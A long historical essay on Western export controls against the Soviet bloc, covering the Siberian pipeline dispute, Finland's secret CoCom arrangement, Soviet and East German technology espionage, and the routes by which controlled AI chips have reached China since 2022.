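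The most bitter dispute was over a gas pipeline that the Soviet Union wanted to build from Siberia to Western Europe, largely with European and Japanese equipment. President Reagan had already restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment as part of his response to martial law in Poland. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies manufacturing under American licence, and applied it to existing deals. France, Britain, West Germany and Italy defied him. The United States penalised several European firms, then lifted the controls in November after the allies agreed to joint studies of trade with the East.

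Europeans called the policy hypocritical because Reagan had lifted the embargo on American grain, which sold well in the Soviet Union, while asking them to give up equipment sales. OTA raised the deeper objection that Washington had decided it understood West European security better than the West Europeans did, and had used its export controls as much against its allies' policies as against Soviet ones. Some claimed that the ban had seriously delayed the pipeline and cost the Soviet Union hard currency, while others doubted it. Either way, the dispute made ordinary security controls harder to defend, since an ally asked to help keep computers from Soviet weapons makers could suspect that the next request would be a response to events in Poland.

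### Finland between Washington and Moscow

Washington could not order neutral governments to join the embargo, but it could make American technology harder for them to get. In January 1985 Reagan told the Defense Department to review licence applications for selected goods going to 15 Western countries outside CoCom, including Finland, Austria, Sweden and Switzerland. These applications took longer and were refused slightly more often than those for CoCom countries. A law passed that July also gave neutral countries an incentive to cooperate. Under Section 5(k), a country that adopted comparable controls could receive the same treatment as a CoCom member.

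Finland had reasons to avoid the subject of export controls. It shared a long border with the Soviet Union, and its leaders thought openly anti-Soviet acts could endanger its independence. It was also the fifth-largest exporter of high technology to the Soviet Union in 1981. Jensen-Eriksen uses Finnish government files, company papers and memoirs to reconstruct what followed.

While openly buying Finnish goods, Soviet officials secretly tried to get Western ones. The KGB had six officers in Helsinki in 1975 to collect scientific and technical information. According to Supo, the Finnish security police, Soviet officials pressed firms that depended on Soviet business to hand over classified items. Supo worked against them with American and British intelligence. The Finnish government could already stop re-exports without mentioning CoCom, because trade with the Soviet Union ran on official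 quotas, companies needed permission to export, and the central bank handled the payments.

Large companies protected their own interests. Nokia was then a conglomerate, and the Soviet Union was the main customer for its telephone equipment. It limited the number of American components in the equipment it sold there. Its head, Kari Kairamo, went hunting with a senior KGB officer and also entertained the American ambassador and Richard Perle. The Americans wanted assurance that Nokia would not pass on their technology, and the Soviets feared that the West might listen to their calls through Nokia's exchanges.

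Perle first applied pressure in March 1984, when the Finnish army wanted American night sights for its anti-tank missiles. He linked the purchase to Finland's re-exports, and the Finnish ambassador complained that the sights were being held "hostage". Finland tightened its rules on goods in transit and added military electronics to its list of controlled arms.

In the mid-1980s, American officials repeatedly told the Finns that no substantial leaks were passing through their country. Perle pressed them anyway, because other governments and firms would resist CoCom's rules if the Soviet Union could place its orders in Finland instead. Earlier, in 1979, an internal Supo memorandum had suggested that "substantial amounts" of embargoed technology were travelling through Finland, which is hard to reconcile with Jensen-Eriksen's conclusion that the channel had never been fully open.

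The real crisis was over two Finnish research submersibles. In 1983 the Soviet Union asked Rauma-Repola, an industrial conglomerate, to build them to dive to six kilometres. The company told the CIA about the request almost at once and met its officers about a dozen times between 1984 and 1986. The officers raised no objection and implied that the planned steel hull would not survive the pressure. The company signed the contract in May 1985.

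The US government reversed its position in February 1986, after realising that the submersibles might work. Perle said that the news had never reached the right people. American experts warned that the Soviet Union could use the vessels to cut Western cables on the seabed or remove the devices that tracked its submarines. Rauma-Repola refused to break its contract. The American ambassador then told President Mauno Koivisto that Washington would freeze export licence applications for goods going to Finland until the two sides settled the matter.

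Finnish industry needed American components, so this was a serious threat. Koivisto replied that he would stop embargoed Western goods from passing through Finland, but had no legal power over a private company's sale of Finnish technology. Forbidding such a sale would also have been hard to reconcile with Finland's neutrality.

The two sides settled in June 1987 with an exchange of letters, which the Finns preferred to a treaty because it was confidential and not legally binding. Rauma-Repola could deliver the two submersibles late and with reduced performance, but could not accept further Soviet orders for them. The Finnish government promised only "information and consultations" on exports of Finnish technology. The Confederation of Finnish Industries, a private body that Kairamo chaired, took on the most awkward job, screening applications for CoCom-level technology and warning the US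 embassy early about possible exports. In return, Finland received 5(k) status, which let its companies buy American technology about as easily as firms in CoCom countries could.

Acting on a confidential promise, Finnish officials then rejected licence applications that broke CoCom's rules, while the foreign ministry publicly denied any official tie to the committee. That secrecy hampered a treason case. In 1991 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of two businessmen who had sold Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union, because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's regulations. The men paid fines under Finnish export rules instead.

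Rauma-Repola delivered two submersibles, which later explored the wreck of the *Titanic*, but never built another. It received inquiries from around the world, and its chief executive believed it had lost what could have been a major business.

The other neutrals faced similar choices. American officials warned Austria in 1984 that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it tightened its controls. It eventually did, but according to the National Academies it controlled only re-exports, as the country of origin required, and did not control exports of Austrian-made goods except to prevent shortages or price swings. In Sweden, a branch of the defence ministry had to approve firms' applications for American goods before Washington would look at them. Even so, by 1988 Sweden was in a worse position than Finland, and it complained. Switzerland already required its firms to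 follow the export rules of the country that supplied the goods, and it was the first neutral country to obtain 5(k) status.

### The 1987 study and its critics

In January 1987 the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* criticised US export controls in detail. The panel that wrote it was hard to dismiss as soft on the Soviet Union. Its chair, Lew Allen, was a former air force chief of staff and director of the National Security Agency, and its members included a former defence secretary, a former deputy director of the CIA and several technology executives. They supported export controls and thought the tightening since the late 1970s had been necessary. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the controls had not significantly improved national security, a harsher judgement than the panel's own.

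The panel complained that the United States controlled too much. In 1985, about $62 billion of exports, or 40 percent of the country's non-military manufactured exports, needed a licence requiring prior approval. Nine in ten individual applications were for sales to non-communist countries. A third were for goods ordinary enough that a CoCom government could approve their sale to the Soviet bloc without asking the committee, and only about 13 percent were for the most sensitive items.

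Delays were often longer than the official figures suggested. The Commerce Department reported an average of 27 days for an individual licence, but firms reported 54 because they counted from the day they posted the application. About 5 percent of cases took more than 100 days. One company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 instrument to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe, while a German competitor sold several similar ones to the bloc. Small firms waited 25 percent longer than large exporters for licences to sell to non-communist countries and were two and a half times as likely to be refused. Japan usually answered such applications in two or three days.

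Newspapers seized on the panel's estimate that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. William Finan, a consultant, produced the estimate by comparing the existing system with an imaginary one in which every CoCom country applied the same controls.

| Loss to the United States, 1985 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales to other non-communist countries | 5.9 |
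| Sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Firms' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Value of refused licences | 0.5 |
| Lost profits on sales by foreign affiliates | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **9.3** |

The figure is therefore an estimate of what the United States lost by being stricter and slower than its allies, and does not cover the whole embargo. The panel acknowledged that the assumptions were debatable and did not base its recommendations on them. It also surveyed 170 firms, 52 percent of which said they had lost sales mainly because of export controls, but companies that dislike the controls may blame them too readily.

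Better evidence came from a brief relaxation of controls. In April 1984 the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for about half the categories of analytic instruments that had needed one, and eight months later it reimposed controls on many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, the panel's analysts found that exports rose to about 7 percent above the expected level during the relaxation, then fell to 12 percent below it after controls returned. This evidence covers a single industry over a short period, but it does not rely on firms' own reports of their losses.

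The panel recommended a shorter list, shared by all the allies, with lower-level items dropping off after four years unless governments justified them again. Countries that enforced the list properly would no longer need American permission for re-exports. Neutral countries could have the same freedom if they also controlled exports of their own products. Finland's promises that summer did not go that far.

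Perle denounced the report and suggested that its authors cared more about business profits than national security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Bryen made a more practical objection in July, when he opposed a bill by Heinz that would have ended 25,000 to 30,000 licences a year for less advanced goods. He argued that if American officials stopped checking these sales, European officials would have to track where the goods went next, and he doubted that they could cope. He asked how the United States would know who had the goods. Heinz answered that controlling things anyone could buy in an electronics shop made allies doubt that Washington was serious.

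In 1985 the Defense Department estimated that the Soviet Union would have saved between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years if it had obtained the technology in 79 refused export applications, and that the West would have had to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. A National Academies panel pointed out that the estimate assumed the Soviet Union could not get the technology elsewhere and could have put it to use. The panel asked for the supporting data but never received them.

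The same Defense Department report put the cost of Soviet acquisitions to the West at perhaps $20 billion to $50 billion a year, a range that the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* repeated in June 1987. The panel found nothing in the report to support that range. No one can simply subtract one side's total from the other's, because the department examined refused sales, mostly direct ones to the Soviet bloc, while most of the losses Finan estimated were in trade between friendly countries.

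### Would a shorter list have made diversion harder?

Removing ordinary computers from the control list would have reduced diversion at once, if only because nobody would have needed to smuggle them. The panel also hoped that a shorter list would give officials more time for sensitive items, since it had found that they took about as long over minor ones when the buyer was in a non-communist country. Allies might also have enforced a shorter list more willingly. British officials said in 1990 that a list should contain only technology that governments could control and that was not freely available elsewhere.

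An earlier reform had disappointed, however. In 1985 the United States stopped requiring individual licences for less sensitive goods going to CoCom countries and expected 15 percent fewer applications, but this drop had not happened by the time of the study. Six months after the change, 17 percent of the applications that officials processed were for sales that no longer needed an individual licence, because exporters had not heard of the new rule or did not trust it. Choosing what to keep on the list was also difficult. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* reports that the panel tried to write better criteria for deciding what to control, and gave up.

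The known cases also suggest that giving licensing officers more time would have helped only against some kinds of fraud. An official with fewer files might have questioned Toshiba Machine's false application. Bruchhausen's group never applied for licences on its shipments to West Germany, so licensing officers would not have seen them even if the control list had been shorter. A shorter list would have made such diversion harder only if governments had reassigned the freed staff to inspect cargo and check buyers.

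## How much did the Soviet bloc obtain, and did the controls still slow it?

Between 1976 and 1980 alone, the Soviet Union obtained more than 30,000 Western machines and samples and over 400,000 documents for its weapons makers, including many that CoCom meant to withhold. The controls probably still slowed those weapons makers by making good equipment scarce, expensive and hard to maintain. Nobody has measured the delay convincingly, because central planning was also holding back the same industries. Central planning also kept factories from making full use of the Western technology they received.

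### From a designer's request to a collection order

The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) brought together the ministers in charge of the main arms industries and coordinated the development of every Soviet weapon. One way it kept projects on schedule was by collecting Western technology. A 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense described the procedure. Engineers in the design bureaus of 12 industries requested particular documents or machines. The VPK turned approved requests into orders, which it called requirements, each with a priority, a spending limit and one or more agencies assigned to carry it out. These agencies were the KGB, the GRU, at least four other Soviet bodies and the East European intelligence services.

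The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for these purchases, a sum the Defense Department valued at $1.4 billion. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed the acquisitions and monitored how the industries used them. The ministries then evaluated what they had received, and the VPK compiled the evaluations into an annual report for the government and the Communist Party leadership.

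One order from the early 1980s was for a Fairchild/Xincom memory tester, the make that Anatoli Maluta had bought in California. The electronics ministry wanted a sample to copy and more testers to use directly in its factories. The VPK gave the job to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB, which obtained the tester. According to the department, copying its design saved several hundred man-years of work.

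Documents could cost the VPK as much as machinery. It budgeted more than 50,000 rubles, about $140,000, for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle, and more than 200,000 rubles for research papers on missile defence. It valued an American MK 46 torpedo at over 1.25 million rubles.

### What the collectors brought back

The white paper's main figures are easy to confuse, partly because the number 3,500 appears twice with different meanings.

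| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 3,500 a year | Orders that the VPK gave its collectors in the early 1980s |
| About one-third | Share of those orders that the collectors met, wholly or partly, each year |
| Over 3,500 in five years | Orders that the collectors met in full from 1976 to 1980 |
| 6,000 to 10,000 a year | Pieces of hardware acquired |
| About 100,000 a year | Documents acquired |
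| Over 5,000 a year | Military research projects that benefited in the early 1980s |
| Over 2,500 in about ten years | Major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, acquired mostly through the separate trade diversion programme |

The Defense Department took the one-third success rate as a strong sign that Western export controls, counterintelligence and industrial security were having an effect. That is plausible, but the rate is weak evidence. Unmet orders stayed on the list, so collectors could meet them a year or two later, and some may have failed for reasons unrelated to Western controls. The number of orders was also growing by about 15 percent a year, which suggests that designers found requests worthwhile.

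The figure of 5,000 projects mostly measures how many military research projects the Soviet Union was running if, as the Office of the Secretary of Defense said, virtually all of them benefited from Western material. The department's breakdown is more informative. Each year Western material changed the technical approach of about a hundred projects, prompted several hundred new ones, and shortened or eliminated stages of more than a thousand. It raised the "technical level" of several thousand others, which could mean a large improvement or very little.

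The benefit was sometimes large. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them five years and about $55 million in research on a radar that let their fighters find and attack aircraft flying below them. Soviet weapons became more advanced, but the department found that the Soviet Union still took about as long as before to bring a new one into service.

Export controls could not have stopped most of the 100,000 documents that arrived each year. About 90 percent were unclassified, and only 10 to 20 percent of those were under commercial, export or other restrictions. On these figures, more than 70,000 documents a year were open to anyone. Collectors read NASA's research reports, searched public databases and went to scientific conferences.

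The National Academies reported in 1987 that, by the Soviet Union's own estimate, about 70 percent of the items it acquired in the West were under export controls. The estimate probably covers a narrower group, since the share can't be that high across all the documents. The white paper gives a similar figure, 76 percent, for the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant, and that figure includes classified material as well as export-controlled goods.

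The National Academies also found that the share was about the same in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, when Western controls were looser. This does not prove that the tightening failed, because the share does not measure how many controlled items got through, and a longer control list makes more of the same purchases count as violations.

The total of 2,500 pieces of microelectronics equipment has a similar problem. Diverters-for-hire supplied much of the equipment, but Western governments did not control the export of some pieces.

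### How far to trust the Farewell documents

Much of this information came from one KGB officer, code-named Farewell, who in 1981 gave the West detailed papers on how the Soviet Union planned, organised and financed its collection of technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the white paper's information to him and notes that no comparable source had become public since.

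The papers are unusually good evidence because officials wrote them for their own superiors and did not expect Westerners to read them. But those officials also benefited from reporting success. A ministry that reported large savings strengthened the case for its next request, and the collection agencies received copies of the annual report that credited them with successes. The Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but it thought these totals were conservative. The ruble figures included salaries and other running costs but not capital costs.

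From 1976 to 1980 the ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles on research, or about 280 million a year, while the VPK set aside about 500 million a year for purchases. If the VPK spent all of that, the programme cost more than it saved. The comparison is rough, since some of the money may have gone unspent and an army may value saving time far more than saving on salaries. But it means that the ruble savings are a poor guide to what the technology was worth.

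The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to emphasise the threat. Later writers have sometimes made its numbers sound more alarming. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes about a thousand KGB agents stealing technology around the world. The white paper gives about the same number for all of Directorate T, the KGB's technology branch, but places fewer than 300 of them abroad.

The 1991 National Academies panel, which had access to highly classified evidence, reported that intelligence agencies still found it difficult to tell how much Western technology had affected Soviet weapons. The Farewell documents are therefore much better evidence of what the Soviet Union wanted and received than of how much difference the technology made.

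### Sales that governments approved

Some of the most criticised transfers broke no rules. In 1972 the United States licensed the export of precision grinding machines used to make small ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the seller was Bryant Grinder and that the machines likely helped the Soviet Union improve its ballistic missile guidance. Guidance systems use gyroscopes, which need very smooth bearings to stay accurate.

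*Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, appears to describe the same sale but does not name the company. In 1961 the Commerce Department revoked similar licences because the bearings had military uses. When the question came up again in 1972, a committee of the agencies concerned unanimously recommended refusal. The White House received this advice just before President Nixon visited Moscow and did not follow it.

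After Nixon's return, the government reconsidered the case on the ground that foreign firms sold comparable machines. The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer, where he watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and concluded they were equally good. The Defense Department withdrew its objection, the committee reversed itself with little discussion, and Commerce approved the licences.

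Nixon's stated policy barred officials from considering foreign competition when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware, and officials knew that these machines would probably ease a military shortage of precision bearings. Supporters of the sale could argue that if it had been refused, an American firm would have lost the order and the Soviet Union would have obtained such machines anyway. But GAO found that the Defense Department had never addressed whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling.

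The effect on missiles is less certain. GAO described a shortage of bearings but did not claim that the machines had made missiles more accurate. If the Soviet Union already had Swiss grinders, as officials had heard, it would be hard to tell how much the American ones contributed. Lind and Mastanduno present the sale as one of CoCom's exceptions, but GAO reported that recent attempts to control such equipment through CoCom had failed, which suggests that Washington was free to decide alone. In either case, the machines were exported under license rather than diverted.

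GAO examined seven other disputed cases. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed five systems for finding oil, which contained a new type of fast processor that could also help a navy find submarines. None of the officials who reviewed the sale noticed this use. In March 1972 Nixon dropped an American objection in CoCom so that foreign firms could compete to sell Poland the technology for mass-producing integrated circuits, the first export of its kind to the Soviet bloc. In seven of the eight cases, officials had recognised the military risk before they approved the sale. Western leaders thus knowingly let the bloc obtain some technology for the sake of better relations and more trade, and better policing would not have stopped those sales.

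### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the CIA revealed soon afterwards that the Soviet Union was catching up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits, because CoCom members had enforced the controls weakly.

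The Pentagon's 1985 white paper put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years a decade later, and attributed the change largely to the manufacturing equipment the Soviet bloc had acquired. If the lead shrank steadily, it would have been eight to ten years when Mountain made his estimate, well above his figure. The two estimates may have measured different things, such as the ability to design a circuit and the ability to mass-produce it.

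Neither Mountain's estimate nor the Pentagon's isolates the effect of CoCom. Suppose that Soviet chip factories were five years behind the West. The embargo delayed them by three years if they would otherwise have been two years behind, but it did not delay them if they would have been five years behind anyway. The measured gap is the same in both cases. Similarly, a gap that shrank under the controls might have shrunk faster without them. Isolating the effect would require estimating how Soviet industry would have developed with free access to Western equipment.

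Broader comparisons suggest that the collection effort did not enable the Soviet Union to catch up. A National Academies panel reported in 1991 that the Soviet Union was on average at least five to ten years behind in most key areas. The panel also cited Defense Department ratings of 20 areas of military technology, which showed the United States leading in 13 in 1986 and 15 in 1990.

The American gain of two areas is less certain than it looks because the list had changed. The 1990 version dropped nuclear warheads, in which the two sides had been equal, and split materials into two entries. The Soviet Union was ahead in one of these, armour, and had also taken the lead in conventional warheads. One of the two new American leads was in power sources, but the earlier rating covered mobile power and the 1990 rating covered pulsed power.

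These ratings compared the state of each technology, not the weapons in service. The panel noted that the Soviet Union had built many effective weapons by concentrating on their development and production.

### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union did not start far behind in computing. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes the MESM, which was working by 1951 and was the first machine of its kind in continental Europe. Two years later the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. But by the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming.

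Much of that lag came from Soviet choices. Soviet officials wanted computers for scientific and engineering calculations, and for a long time they saw little need for machines to handle payrolls, stock records and other business data. In the United States, this business work created a huge market. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of its important M-20 and M-220 models in about 15 years. The M-220 appeared in late 1964, six years after the first large commercial American computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes, as the M-220 did. Goodman thinks the Soviet armed forces could have had better machines sooner if they had pressed for them.

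In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to rely on foreign designs. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis on export controls and Soviet computing, describes a resolution that made imported computers part of an ambitious plan to expand domestic production. Soviet institutes then abandoned much of their own work and began taking Western machines apart to learn how to reproduce them. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

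The result was a family of computers called Ryad, which followed the architecture of IBM's 360 and later its 370. A computer's architecture is the set of instructions and data formats that its programs rely on, so two machines with the same architecture can run the same programs even if their parts are different. Because Soviet engineers copied IBM's architecture, they did not have to design a system from scratch, but they still had to manufacture circuits, memories and disk drives good enough to make it work.

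The Soviets also had to keep copying. In the mid-1970s the radio industry ministry asked the VPK for technical documents on several IBM 370 models, dated 1974 or later, and for information about new IBM projects. The VPK gave the order to the KGB. Even a perfect Soviet copy of the 370 would have reproduced a computer that IBM was preparing to replace. Chris Miller, a historian whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that copying condemned the Soviet Union to permanent backwardness.

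Soviet copying of Western chips worked well at first. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original. Soviet engineers based one microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and gave it an equivalent part number, KR580IK80A, to avoid confusion. They also copied a family of Texas Instruments circuits and used the copies in missiles and other weapons from the mid-1970s.

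The department expected newer chips to be harder to copy. An engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and then master the manufacturing steps, which are not visible in the finished chip. The department thought this would take so long that the gap would widen again.

### Why owning a machine was not enough

Goodman, like the Bucy report three years earlier, distinguishes a product from the know-how behind it. A smuggled computer comes with only part of that know-how, and unlike Toshiba Machine's Soviet customers, its owner can't easily call the manufacturer for a missing manual or a spare part.

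Even Soviet-made computers lacked support. American computer firms had grown partly out of the business-machine industry, whose salesmen and repairmen already knew their customers, but the Soviet Union had no such industry. It also restricted foreign travel by its specialists, so they learned mostly from technical literature and missed the personal contact that passes on practical skills. Political restrictions then kept the knowledge that did arrive from spreading within the country.

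Galeev and Sastry also describe archival records in which Soviet ministries, enterprises and intelligence departments competed for the same Western computers and often outbid one another. A truck factory, several military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM machine. Some ministries requested identical computers through more than one intelligence agency. The white paper also found that the VPK and the trade diversion programme sometimes sought the same products, so Soviet buyers could be spending scarce foreign currency bidding against each other.

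Soviet factory managers had little reason to take risks with a new machine, because they had no reward comparable to the large profit a Western firm could make from a better process. For example, Soviet chemical plants bought Western equipment and went on depending on it without learning to build their own, according to Philip Hanson's research, which Lind and Mastanduno summarise. The managers of one plant made a British supplier change an instruction from "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

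### Testing the effect in East Germany

The best measurement of what stolen technology was worth comes from East Germany. Its security ministry, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West, and by luck the database survived the regime's fall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to test whether industries that received more of this information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. An earlier working paper with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) explains the method in detail.

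East German companies ordered stolen technology much as Soviet design bureaus did. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The computer maker Robotron also ordered information on the same chip. Informants delivered relevant material in May, June and September 1988, at least a year and a half after Biermann's request, and Carl Zeiss Jena still had to learn to use it.

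The database covers 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff had described each item with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 items concerned computers, office machines and electronics, far more than any other sector.

For each sector they estimated total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then related the change in the gap between West and East over three years to the information received in the previous three. In simplified form, their equation is:

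Δ ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y) + ηP − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + sector and period effects + error

A_W and A_E are West and East German productivity in the sector, and the left-hand side is the change in the gap between them. S is the number of stolen items, and Y is the sector's East German output. P is the difference between the two countries' ratios of patent applications to output, which stands in for ordinary research. The next term accounts for the possibility that an industry that is far behind may catch up faster anyway. The sector effects remove constant differences between industries, and the period effects remove anything that affected all industries at the same time.

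If espionage helped, more stolen information would mean a smaller gap, and ρ would be negative. The estimate was −0.049. Sectors and periods typically differed by about 1.4 stolen items per million euros of output, so a sector that received that much more information narrowed its gap by 0.049 × 1.4, or roughly 7 percent, over three years.

This could still be a coincidence if the Stasi had sent its informants to industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the test using only information from informants who were already in place at the start of the period, since the Stasi could not have chosen them with later developments in mind. Another test used the times when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the original test. They also found no effect on the gaps between West Germany and other developed economies, which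 the stolen information should not have affected.

A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and industries already close to West German standards gained the most. This fits the Soviet experience, in which a factory needed considerable skill to use what it received.

Espionage narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany but left most of it in place. Glitz and Meyersson concluded that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was 35 percent as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 30 percent as productive without the stolen information.

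Electronics, the industry that received the most stolen information, shows this most clearly. In the 2017 version, West German productivity in that sector was about five times East Germany's in 1989, and would have been between six and seven times as high without espionage.

Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had earlier judged the whole effort a failure, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and because the state spent more and more on stealing technology and less on developing it. The productivity results count against her overall verdict, but the patent results support her view that espionage damaged research.

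The results may not carry over to the Soviet Union, partly because East German informants shared a language with their main target. The study measured how information affected industrial productivity. It did not measure the quality of weapons, cover the machines that diverters shipped, or test the embargo directly. It does show that East German industry was short of Western knowledge, so withholding that knowledge could have harmed it, but CoCom was only one reason for the shortage.

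### Embargo or central planning?

Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped delay progress. Lind and Mastanduno, who regard his study as authoritative, agree that the controls likely mattered, but think the inefficiency of the Soviet economy was perhaps the main reason the Soviet Union lagged behind. Galeev and Sastry are more favourable to the controls and write that CoCom worked for all practical purposes.

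Part of this disagreement is about CoCom's purpose. If it was meant to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, it failed, because Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. The West did keep its lead in technology, so if preserving that lead was the purpose, the disagreement is about why the lead survived.

The Soviet chemical industry stayed dependent on Western equipment even though Western firms sold to it openly, which is good evidence that planning mattered. Soviet computing also fell behind partly because officials saw little use for computers in business. Soviet civilian industry therefore probably would not have caught up even if CoCom had never existed.

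The case that the embargo slowed the Soviet bloc is stronger for the arms industry. The military had the best engineers, the first claim on money and equipment, and a reasonable record of innovation, so poor management explains less of its lag. CoCom also wanted to hold back the military more than any other customer. The military had to order many of its Western machines from intelligence officers and smugglers, who were slower and less reliable than an ordinary supplier, and the smugglers charged extra for risk.

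The two explanations are also linked. A country that is bad at inventing depends more on foreign technology, so an embargo can do it more harm. But if its factories are also bad at using what they import, it loses less when the imports stop. Both were true of the Soviet Union, so historians can't attribute a separate number of years of the Soviet lag to each explanation.

Cappiello argues that the two sides' policies together widened the gap. Within months of the United States deciding to license production lines for simple computers to Eastern Europe, Moscow chose to depend on foreign designs, which gave its opponents more power over its progress. She infers the connection largely from how closely one decision followed the other, and the Soviet leadership also had domestic reasons to save money on research. But after 1967 Soviet designers aimed to match each new Western computer, and CoCom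 could make those computers harder to get.

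## How do controlled AI chips reach China today?

If US prosecutors are right, smugglers have mostly moved AI chips to China inside complete servers. A company in Southeast Asia buys the servers in its own name, then passes them on. Chinese companies also get computing power without smuggling, by buying weaker chips under American licences and renting powerful ones in foreign data centres. Huawei also obtained chips that a Taiwanese factory had made for another customer. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The estimate's 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and most of the case evidence behind it comes from two companies' dealings that no court has yet tried.

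### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China any chip that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Developers need both features to train large AI models, which run on thousands of chips at once. The rule stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

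BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, which brought both new models under control. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Malaysia and Singapore were not among the added countries. An exporter could still send H100s to a data centre there without a licence if the buyer was not a Chinese company and the exporter had no reason to expect the chips to be sent elsewhere. Sending them on to China still needed American permission, under the same kind of re-export rule that annoyed the allies in the 1980s.

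Nvidia next designed the H20, a slower chip that met the 2023 limits. In April 2025, BIS began requiring a licence to export it. The US government relented in July, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. BIS set the terms in January 2026. Officials now review applications for chips up to about that level case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. Exporters must screen the Chinese buyer and show that American customers will still have enough chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a model to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. The January terms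 did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. In April 2026 Epoch AI was still uncertain how many more chips would enter China legally under the looser rules.

### Why buyers still wanted banned chips

Analysts add up different chip models using the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch bases it on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. By this measure, an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, and a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, judging from Epoch's totals.

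The price per H100-equivalent helps to explain why smuggling continued while Nvidia could legally sell H20s to China. According to Epoch, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 ban. These amounted to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. The Supermicro servers in the largest smuggling case sold for $2.5 billion and contained an estimated 141,000 H100-equivalents, at about $18,000 each. Smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the Supermicro figure to no more than $36,000.

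This comparison exaggerates the advantage of the banned chips because the unit does not measure memory speed, and the H20's fast memory helps when a company runs a finished model. For training, however, smuggled chips could give a buyer far more computing speed per dollar than Nvidia's licensed chips.

### Four routes, two of them legal

| Route | What enters China | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
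| Smuggling | Chips or whole servers bought elsewhere | Illegal without a licence |
| Licensed sale | Approved models, such as the H20 and H200 | Legal on the licence's terms |
| Manufacture for a hidden customer | Chips a foreign factory makes for a false or incomplete customer name | Illegal if the real customer is barred |
| Remote rental | Only the results of the computing | Generally legal |

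The best-known hidden customer is Huawei. It designs its own AI processors, called Ascend, but since 2020 American rules have barred the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for it, because TSMC's factories depend on American technology. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) in an Ascend 910B. TSMC had made a matching die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

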